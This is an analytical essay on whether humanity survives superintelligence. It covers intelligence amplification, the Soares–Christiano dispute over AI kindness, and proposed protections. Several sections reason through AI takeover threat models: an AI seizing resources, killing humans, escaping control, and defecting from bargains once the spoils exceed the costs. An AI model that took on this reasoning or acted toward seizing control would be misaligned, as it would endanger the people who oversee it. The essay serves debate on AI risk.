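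But G depends on what governments believe. If a government expected to lose control of any superintelligence it built, it would gain nothing by building one first and would have its own reasons to refuse. Vinge said that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Governments would therefore join the race he describes either for the advantage they get from weaker systems built along the way, or because they wrongly expect to stay in control. Both are realistic, because each improvement can be profitable and safe enough by itself, and nobody knows exactly which one would make the system uncontrollable.

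States have restrained some technologies, with mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and allies' promises of protection helped, despite the obvious military advantage of having a bomb. The Soviet Union, however, joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997, but a country gives up very little by refusing to clone people.

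Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose not to walk through. These cases support his view that refusal is possible, but none closely matches AI, which brings civilian profits as well as military power. The nuclear agreements also limited how many countries had the bomb but did not prevent its invention, and one superintelligence might be enough to end human dominance.

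A ban on the most advanced AI would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, because training such a model takes large data centres, a great deal of electricity, and chips that very few companies can make. This advantage would shrink with time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in five years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, unless the agreement also slowed the research that makes AI more efficient.

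## Whether humans could become the successors themselves

The arguments about takeover and economic competition depend on the assumption that people stay much as they are while machines improve. Humans would be harder to displace if their own minds improved too. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and hoped it would let humans fill the role machines might otherwise take.

### Vinge's case for amplification

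Vinge thought amplification might be easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Engineers who extend a human mind start with something that works, so they don't first have to work out what a mind is, as they would if they built one from scratch. He also thought amplification was already under way without most people noticing. In 1993, someone with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

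Several of Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted people to have computer access without being tied to one spot, and software that took guidance from its users as well as giving them answers. Both are now common, and neither has produced a superhuman mind. He also considered wiring computers directly to the brain. He thought a link of only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes, placed with great precision.

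Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he had not. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be gentler than an amplified human one. In Vinge's best case, humans become their own successors, and he hoped that remembering their origins would restrain them. That is a weak safeguard, since people who have escaped poverty don't always treat the poor well.

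### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil is more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeats his forecast that humans will merge with AI by about 2045. He expects that in the 2030s people will start connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons running on remote computers. AI would then extend people's minds instead of competing with them. He agrees that nobody can comprehend the result today, but expects people's understanding to grow fast enough for them to adapt.

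His timetable leaves a gap, however, because he expects machines to match humans by 2029, some years before many brains could be connected to them. During those years, people would need some other way to stay in control. If an intelligence explosion happened then, merging might be possible only if the machines allowed it. But capable AI under human control could greatly speed up the research that merging requires.

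### Brain-computer interfaces

The most direct route to a merger is an implant that reads signals from the brain. Neuralink, which Musk founded, uses a robot to sew fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. When a user tries to move, the electrodes pick up electrical activity, and software learns which patterns go with which intentions. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, got his implant in January 2024 (Vance, *The Merge*). By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants. American regulators had also allowed it to begin a larger trial but had not approved the implant for sale (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

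Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which reflects how quickly and accurately a person picks targets on a screen. One Neuralink participant reached 11.32 in 2026, according to Chip.pl's Polish article *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), which warns that laboratories use different tasks and methods. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people using a mouse typically manage 8 to 10.

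Implants can also let people produce text. In a separate trial, one participant typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, and got 1.6 per cent of the words wrong (Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026)). A participant in Neuralink's speech trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a Russian news article. Both speeds are slower than conversation, which runs at about 140 words a minute.

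These rates can transform the life of someone who can't move or speak, but they are close to what other people achieve with their hands, and slower than talking. The cursor record is about a ninth of the 100 bits a second that Vinge had in mind for stroke patients.

Adding electrodes may not raise the rates much further. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes how much an implant can record from how quickly a person can form and confirm an intention. People make deliberate choices at roughly 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and solving a Rubik's cube, and even with a perfect implant, a novelist would still have to decide what to write.

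The figure is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. It also cites critics who say the unconscious control of movement carries far more information than deliberate thought. Jiang allows that a faster stream of plans might lie behind people's slow output, but nobody has found one.

In *Think Fast*, the company Paradromics reports a rate of over 200 bits a second for its own device. It played tones to sheep and identified the tones from the animals' brain activity, so the figure measures how fast the device can read information from the brain, not how fast a sheep or a person could choose to express it.

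Sending skills into the brain may be harder still. A pianist's skill depends on hand size, muscle strength and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Jiang argues that one pianist's brain activity, if copied into somebody else, would not match that person's body.

Neuralink has connected an implant to Grok, an AI model. A man who can no longer move or speak thinks of a command, and Grok carries it out on his computer. This gives him what other people get by talking to an AI agent, but in both cases the AI carries out most of the task. A faster connection lets a person give commands sooner but doesn't make them any better at the task.

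### Embryo selection

Genetic enhancement would change the brain before birth. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants linked to intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest total. The expected gain over an average embryo is

gain = m × s

Here s is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, and m is how many standard deviations above their average the best embryo is expected to score. For ten embryos m is about 1.54, and for a hundred about 2.51.

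In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the genetic tests then available would give a gain of about 2.5 points. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had calculated what a much better test might achieve, taking s to be 7.5 points. This gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos and about 19 for the best of a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred therefore adds only about 7 points, and most couples could not produce even ten.

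The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was already selling such screening to parents and claiming that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than 6 IQ points. Even a gain of 19 points would only move an average child into roughly the top tenth of the population. That could matter a great deal to the child, and to science if millions of parents used screening, but it would not produce a posthuman.

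Selection repeated over several generations could go further. Researchers might eventually fit those generations into a few years by making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. They have done this in mice but have not yet made usable human eggs this way.

However large the gain from embryo selection, the child still has to grow up. A baby born in 1993, when Vinge presented his paper, turned 33 in 2026. During those years, computers went from losing to the world chess champion to solving famous problems in mathematics. Embryo selection could help humans keep up only if AI progress stopped or slowed enormously.

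### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would avoid the slowness of biology by moving a human mind onto a computer. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them. They would then trace every neuron and connection to make a map called a connectome. They would use recordings from living brains to work out how the neurons behave, then run the resulting model in a simulated or robotic body.

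*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains how brain emulation differs from imitation. A language model trained on your diary might write as you do, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would remember the event, or report that it didn't, because it would reproduce the processes that cause your behaviour.

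| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 285 million | Complete |
| Fruit fly (male) | 166,700 | 516,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1,200 | Small pieces |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | Small pieces |

The fly's neuron count comes from Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The researchers who mapped the fly found more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

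Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 a neuron for the first roundworm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose writer also worked on the Zanichelli report, estimates that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 a neuron, or around $120 billion for a human brain.

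Emulating a person would take more than a map of the brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, controlling a simulated body. The virtual fly walks and grooms itself, but Nexithon Technologies points out that it can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. A person emulated in the same way couldn't form new memories either.

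Researchers also don't know which details an emulation needs. Neurons respond to chemicals that spread through the brain, and most connectomes record little about the molecules that determine how a neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Computing power may be a smaller obstacle. A Japanese supercomputer has simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. But the model combined data from many animals rather than copying one mouse. The Asimov Press writer expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, not the next few years.

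### Whether the human part would keep contributing

One objection to merging is that the machine part would improve much faster than the brain. Neurons work at a few hundred cycles a second and computer chips at several billion. A company can also copy a program in minutes or replace it with a better one, but it can't do either with a brain.

Kurzweil's own figures illustrate the problem. He expects the artificial parts of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time brains connect to remote computers, and he expects our minds to be millions of times larger by 2045. The biological brain would provide about 0.1 per cent of the total at a thousand to one, and 0.0001 per cent at a million to one, so by then the mind would lose almost none of its capacity if the brain fell asleep.

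The human part of a partly artificial mind could be small and still be in charge, just as a chief executive does only a tiny share of a company's work. Vinge, for example, describes a superhuman whose self-aware part is no more intelligent than a person. The human part could choose the aims and leave the artificial parts to work out how to achieve them. But if it could no longer follow their work, it would mostly be approving their decisions, like an executive who can't follow the company's reports.

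Chess provides some evidence on how long a weaker partner stays useful. In 1993 Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments, to see whether a person could make a strong program even stronger. Kasparov promoted the same idea after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, and such teams became known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs did better than the best humans and the best machines on their own in "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won the first tournament in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. People could therefore still improve on the machines' play about a decade after Deep Blue beat the world champion.

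The human role shrank as the programs, known as engines, got better. At first people chose the strategy and left the calculations to the engine. Kasparov observed that they later moved towards "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted their plans (*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024)). The free engine Stockfish later gained about 130 rating points with a single release in 2020 (*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026)). By the Elo formula, the new version should score about 68 points in a hundred games against the old one.

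In centaur chess, where a person and an engine play as a team, the person can change the team's play only by overruling the engine. Suppose a player does this ten times in a match. With a fallible engine, six changes might be improvements and four mistakes. With a much stronger engine, perhaps one is an improvement and nine are mistakes, and the team would do better if the player left the engine alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point, that once-valuable human help may come to make no difference or do harm.

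Many studies would miss this change. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that evidence that people play better with AI doesn't show that the pair plays better than the AI alone. Shoresh's simulations suggest that a weaker partner may still help. Combining human-like and machine players had a large potential gain, but an expert could identify only a small part of the situations in which each partner had the advantage. The human's good ideas might then go unused because nobody could tell them from the bad ones.

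Unlike life, chess has an aim fixed by its rules. The human part of a merged mind could still choose the mind's goals after it had stopped helping to achieve them. But waiting for a brain to approve each decision would slow the merged mind down, and rivals that stopped waiting would have an advantage. The human part would keep its role only if the merged minds wanted it to, or if everyone agreed to wait for the brain's approval.

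### Whether an upload would be the same person

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), part of a longer paper from 2010, Chalmers largely accepts the objection about speed. He thinks people who want to match artificial minds will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. They could gradually replace the brain with artificial parts, or scan it and improve the copy. He asks separately whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

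Chalmers thinks a brain would probably still be conscious after all its neurons were replaced with chips that do exactly the same job. He imagines replacing them one at a time, while the person keeps behaving normally and saying that everything feels the same. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish suddenly with the loss of one neuron or fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed, and Chalmers finds both unlikely.

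His discussion of identity includes an argument for pessimism. Suppose a scanner copies your brain without harming it. You are still there, so the copy must be somebody else, even though it remembers your life. It would be strange if destroying your brain made the copy you. Destructive scanning would then kill you and leave behind someone very like you.

Chalmers bases his argument for optimism on gradual replacement. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of your brain each month with parts that work just as well. You would seemingly survive each operation. After a hundred months, your brain would be entirely artificial, and you would apparently still be there. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safer way to upload.

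The two arguments are hard to separate. The doctors could do all the replacements in a year, a day or a second, and it is hard to see why survival should depend on the speed. But replacing the whole brain in a second looks much like destroying it and making a copy. People can therefore conclude either that scanning is safe or that gradual replacement slowly kills the patient, depending on whether they start by trusting gradual replacement or fearing scanning.

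Whether an upload would still be you matters a great deal if you're thinking of uploading, but it matters less to whether humanity would continue. Humanity already continues through children, who aren't the same people as their parents. An upload that wasn't you might still love your family, share your sense of humor and care about the things you cared about. In that sense it would have a stronger claim to be humanity's successor than a machine built from scratch.

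That resemblance might not last. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person, but he feared that a mind that kept growing might feel little for the person it began as. If the growth happened in small steps, like the monthly operations, the same reasoning would imply that the person survives. But small changes add up, so the same person can come to want different things, as you have since you were two.

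Whether posthumans would count as a continuation of humanity is partly a matter of definition. For the humans alive at the time, it would matter more whether posthumans still cared about them, and posthumans might not, even though they had once been human.

### People who do not change

Not everyone could take these routes. Embryo selection does nothing for people already born. Some people could not afford brain surgery or would be too ill for it, and others would refuse it on religious or moral grounds. If a minority became far more capable, descendants of humans would run the world, but most living humans would have lost their influence. Unenhanced people might find this much like being ruled by AI.

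Cheap forms of amplification could still spread widely, as mobile phones did. Vinge observed that losing a competition in the modern world is seldom deadly, because the losers can copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. These options would help people who could get an implant a few years late, but not those who could never have one. People who didn't want to change would also face pressure to do so. Parents who disapproved of embryo selection might choose it anyway if they thought their child would otherwise be unable to find work. Vinge hoped that people who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, but they would have no way to ensure it.

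## Whether unmodified humans could live on under more capable minds

Humans could lose their dominance and still survive, in comfort or in misery. They might keep some self-rule, meaning a say in how they live, while more capable minds decided everything else. A well-fed prisoner survives with some welfare but little self-rule. Survival can also refer either to the species or to individual people, since a thousand people in a reserve would keep the species going even if the other eight billion had died.

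Nobody has seen humans live under more capable minds. The closest evidence comes from animals that live alongside people and from the Neanderthals, a human species that disappeared after ours reached Europe.

### Apes, Neanderthals and ants

Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals, but this has not protected them from us. Africa once had one to two million and now has fewer than 460,000, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (2025). Hardly anyone intended this decline. People cleared forest for crops, mines and roads, and poaching, the pet trade and disease reduced the population further. National protected areas cover only 17 per cent of the western chimpanzee's range.

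The number of mountain gorillas has risen from under 620 to more than 1,000, while the number of eastern lowland gorillas has fallen by about 60 per cent, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026), a German news report. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that people living nearby receive a share of the fees tourists pay to see the gorillas, which gives them a reason to want the animals alive. But diseases caught from humans remain one of the biggest threats, so even people who admire the gorillas can harm them. People also set the boundaries of the park in which the gorillas choose what to eat and where to sleep.

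Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had been spreading through Europe for several thousand years. In November 2026 Marco Vidal-Cordasco and two colleagues published a computer model of that period, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*. They estimated how much food each part of Europe offered as the climate changed, then simulated the movements of both species thousands of times. When modern humans stayed few, Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of the simulations, even in severe climates, according to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026). Extinction was much more likely when modern humans became numerous, though the model gave modern humans no advantage in intelligence or weapons. Neanderthals lost territory in bad periods, and modern humans were living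 there by the time conditions improved.

A simulation can show that competition was enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction, but not that it did. Researchers have also blamed inbreeding, but a 2026 study of DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France found few signs of it (reported in Comănescu (2026), *Misterul dispariției omului de Neanderthal*). Some scientists prefer to speak of assimilation, because people outside Africa still carry a few per cent Neanderthal DNA (UNIAN, *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*). *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) proposes that repeated small waves of immigrants could have absorbed them. But the Neanderthals from Belgium and France had no recent modern human ancestors, according to Playtech's *Nu erau condamnați genetic*, so absorption probably doesn't explain the disappearance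 there.

On any of these accounts, the Neanderthals died out, though some of their genes survived. This is the closest known case of one human-like species displacing another, and it may have happened without hostility. But the two species hunted the same animals on the same land, whereas humans and AI might not compete so directly.

Ants have thrived beside humans, and there are now about 20 quadrillion of them, or some 2.4 million for each person. They can live on scraps and under paving stones, and they breed faster than people can poison them. Humans would struggle to live this way beside more capable minds, because a child takes nearly twenty years to grow up and needs farmland, clean water and a tolerable climate.

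| | Survival | Welfare | Self-rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas | Few, but increasing | Mostly that of wild animals | In daily life | People value them |
| Chimpanzees | Declining | Worse where forest is lost | In daily life | People want their land |
| Neanderthals | Extinct | Unknown | Probably until the end | Perhaps competition for food and land |
| Ants | Thriving | Unknown | Within the colony | They need little that people want |
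| Chickens | More than 20 billion | Often very poor | Almost none | People eat them and their eggs |

Chickens are numerous because they are useful to humans, but their usefulness hasn't given them good lives. Of the reasons in the table, only being valued for its own sake gives the weaker party much hope of both surviving and living well, and even that depends on what the stronger party thinks is good for it.

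### Whether there would be room for both

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that AI would have little reason to compete with us for the Earth, because humans live in a thin, wet layer at the planet's surface and water damages machines. He expects AI to prefer the cold vacuum of space, where it would have far more energy than people could ever need.

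AI might eventually move into space, but today it runs in data centres on land, many of them cooled with water. Computers would be harder to cool in space, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiation. Any move into space would have to start with mines, factories and launch sites on Earth, so competition with humans for land and energy would be greatest in the early years.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford offered another reason for calm in the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. He expected most of humanity to take no part in the Singularity and to barely notice if a small group passed "beyond view". He added that this group would still need physical necessities and would have to deal with the rest of us to get them. If he was right, unmodified people could survive and keep their welfare and self-rule. But his two points are hard to reconcile. A group that depended on other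 people for food and power would have strong reasons to influence them, and a group that built its own mines and power stations would need the same resources as everyone else.

Humans could also be safe because AI needed them. Stock observes that people already work late into the night to build data centres, make chips and dig up rare earths, and he asks why a superintelligence would get rid of such willing servants. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. This protection would end once robots could do the work. Stock also says an AI that had tired of humans could wait a century while they came to rely on it for everything, and then switch itself off.

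Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, has pointed out that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, if someone could explain the work and agree on what the ants would get in return. Humans and AI can talk, so trade would be easier, but it would still have to be worth more to the AI than the alternatives. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people keep cows because they can't yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful, and that a capable enough AI could take a person apart and build a better trading partner.

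### What sparing the Earth would cost

Suppose that AI did spread into space and surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that now reaches us. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. The share it receives is therefore

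πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

with both distances in metres. That is 4.5 ten-billionths, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Sparing the Earth might also slow the AI down. Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, guessed that keeping the planet fit for humans would delay expansion by more like a month than a year. Delay is costly because the limit on how far anything can travel, now about 16.6 billion light years, shrinks by roughly one light year for every year of waiting. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so a month's delay loses about

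3 × (1/12) / (16.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^−11

of the reachable volume, or one part in 66 billion.

Sparing humans would take a tiny share of a civilisation's resources only if it could use the whole Sun. If AI had only the Earth, it would have to give up a large share, since farming alone takes up more than a third of the land. Chimpanzees face the same problem with us. Many people would gladly give up a billionth of their income to save them, but the chimpanzees need forests that other people want now.

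In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky disputed the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because it would lose little by doing so. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it, though he might spend it on something he wanted. Likewise, an AI that cared nothing for humans would do slightly better by taking all the sunlight.

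He also argues against relying on an AI to be satisfied with less. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work, because that would take the least effort.

The comparison with Arnault is a fair reply to the claim that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources, but it is a less reliable guide to what an AI would do. Arnault could grant about 2.2 billion requests for $77 before his money ran out, and nothing distinguishes one stranger's request from the rest. Humanity would be the civilisation that built the AI and wrote most of what it first learned, which might make the AI more likely to care about us, or at least to notice us.

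### The dispute over slight kindness

Keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a faint preference for it in an AI could decide whether they live. Christiano and Soares disagreed in 2023 about how likely AI is to have such a preference.

Soares argued that a completely indifferent AI would kill us. It would have other uses for the Earth's energy and sunlight, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival. He thought removing humans would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Another commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need. People guarded this way would survive but have hardly any autonomy.

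Christiano accepted that an indifferent AI might kill everyone but doubted that AI would be that indifferent. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, avoiding harm to strangers, and even honouring gods they doubt exist. He later estimated that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only example we have of minds this intelligent, so he found it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind. Developers also train AI on human writing and reward it for appearing considerate, which might make it somewhat considerate in reality.

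Soares replied that caring about people in the wrong way could be as bad as not caring. An AI might grant people wishes that ruined them. For example, if it gave a baby what the baby wanted, it might never let the baby grow up. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would be tempted to teach it friendship instead of respecting its own wishes. People who want to preserve nature might redesign it to end wild animals' suffering, and an AI could similarly preserve a version of humanity that we would barely recognise.

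Christiano thought this made kindness sound harder than it is. He argued that an ordinarily kind person who is trying to help you will try something else if you object strongly, and that you don't need subtle philosophy to notice that people don't want to die. Soares still expected the worst, but the discussion moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and change them to suit itself.

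Yudkowsky thinks that building an AI that cares slightly about people is as hard as building one that cares completely. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares it to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time. Programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if concern for people is a single complicated thing that is either there or not. But human concern is often partial and inconsistent, and training might produce something similar in AI.

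The dispute remains unsettled because it concerns which values future AI would keep once it no longer needed people's approval. Christiano himself put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, in which gaining a few days could decide the outcome and no side would delay to protect bystanders. He also pointed out that an AI might slightly dislike humans and, if sparing them requires giving up almost nothing, would have little reason to tolerate them.

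### Proposed protections

Most proposals start with alignment and aim to give AI a lasting concern for human welfare. Developers would have to succeed at this and also choose the right kind of concern. An AI that valued only health and comfort might stop people from making any decision they could regret. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joseph Carlsmith discusses a kind of niceness that includes respecting others' boundaries, even when they want different things and are too weak to defend those boundaries. An AI with this kind of niceness would protect people's self-rule as well as their welfare.

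Stewart doubts that people could rely on any concern AI had for them. He argues that AI can't feel pain or love because it has no nervous system, so its ethics could change whenever its calculations did. Human sympathy is also inconsistent, since someone can cry over a gorilla and then eat a chicken raised entirely indoors.

Hanson trusts law more than shared values to protect humans who live off their investments. Younger workers today could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but the laws that protect pensioners also protect everyone else, and workers don't want to weaken them. AI systems that needed contracts and property to deal with one another would have a similar reason to leave human property alone. If the law held, humans could live on a very small share of the available resources, since all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

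This protection requires many AI systems that need the law, because a single superintelligence with no rivals would have no use for courts. Humans would also have to belong to the same legal system, and history gives reason to worry that they might not. American courts protected settlers' property while the United States took most of Native Americans' land. Yudkowsky makes the related point that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

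Humans might do better to strike a bargain early, while AI still needs their work, their electricity and their permission. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose from a conflict. An AI that acts only from self-interest will keep such a bargain as long as

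T + F > S

where T is what it gains from continuing to deal with people, F is what a fight would cost it, and S is what it could seize. As AI becomes more capable, T and F probably both fall, and the bargain gets weaker just as people come to need it most. To last, it would need an AI that valued keeping its word, or some outside power able to enforce the terms.

Christiano suggested a stranger bargain. In possible futures where humans stayed in control, they could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believed it had defeated them, and reward it if it treated them kindly. A real AI that had just won might then wonder whether it was in one of these simulations, and spare people in case it was. This could work only if humans can build simulations that a superintelligence can't recognise, and if the AI believes they would give the reward.

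Vinge reported a similar idea from Good, who called it the Meta-Golden Rule. Vinge paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find the source. He thought it wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends didn't believe it because the benefit of following it was so hard to explain.

A superior has no obvious reason to care how a mind treated its inferiors. But a superintelligence might suspect that it would someday meet older minds from another star, or be overtaken by a successor it built, and that they would judge it by how it had treated its own inferiors. To spare the Earth's sunlight, it would have to give up one part in 2.2 billion of the energy it could collect from the Sun. If good treatment by a superior were worth everything it had, it should follow the rule when the chance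 of being rewarded exceeded one in 2.2 billion. But it would have to subtract the chance of meeting a superior who rewarded the opposite, perhaps one who despised waste. Nobody knows how to estimate either chance, so the AI may be unable to tell whether it should follow the rule.

Vinge added that if we were able to follow the rule, that might bear on whether such kindness is plausible in our universe. Our treatment of mountain gorillas is modest evidence that it is, but our treatment of chickens is much stronger evidence against it.

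### Life without control

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do in a world where technology had solved every practical problem. They would not need to work, and many of their other activities would lose their purpose too. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a machine might be better than parents at teaching and comforting their child.

Bostrom thinks humans could still live good lives under more capable minds. They could feel intense pleasure, appreciate beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball into a hole using only clubs. Machines might be unable to take over some purposes, such as keeping a promise to a friend who wanted you in particular to keep it. Bostrom's utopia doesn't require humans to have lost control, but people who had lost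 it could live in much the same way if AI provided everything.

Many philosophers would say that comfort isn't enough. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, and argued that most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as though they had. This objection doesn't count heavily against Bostrom's utopia, where people could really climb mountains and raise families, but it is stronger against Vinge's suggestion that humans might receive "the appearance of being masters", because their sense of being in charge would be false.

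The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, people living under AI would be unfree however well it treated them. They would also have no remedy if it stopped treating them well. Self-rule is therefore partly a safeguard for their survival and welfare, though they would need it less if the AI's values were good and reliably fixed.

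Loss of control can also harm welfare directly. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin told residents on one floor of a nursing home that they were responsible for their daily choices and gave each a plant to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. Eighteen months later, 15 per cent of the first group had died, compared with 30 per cent of the second. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the difference in deaths could be due to chance, but the first group was happier and more active.

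Those residents gained control only over their own daily lives. Most people alive now have almost no influence on world affairs, and many have good lives. Under AI, people might lose their say over the planet's future but still choose their work, friends and beliefs, and perhaps govern their own towns.

The Amish live somewhat as unmodified humans might under more capable minds. About 400,000 Amish, mostly in the United States, limit their use of modern technology and run many of their own schools, though the more than 300 million people around them could overrule them. In 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Their population doubles about every 20 years. They have done well without power over their neighbours, but they own their farms, can vote if they choose, and can take a dispute to a human judge.
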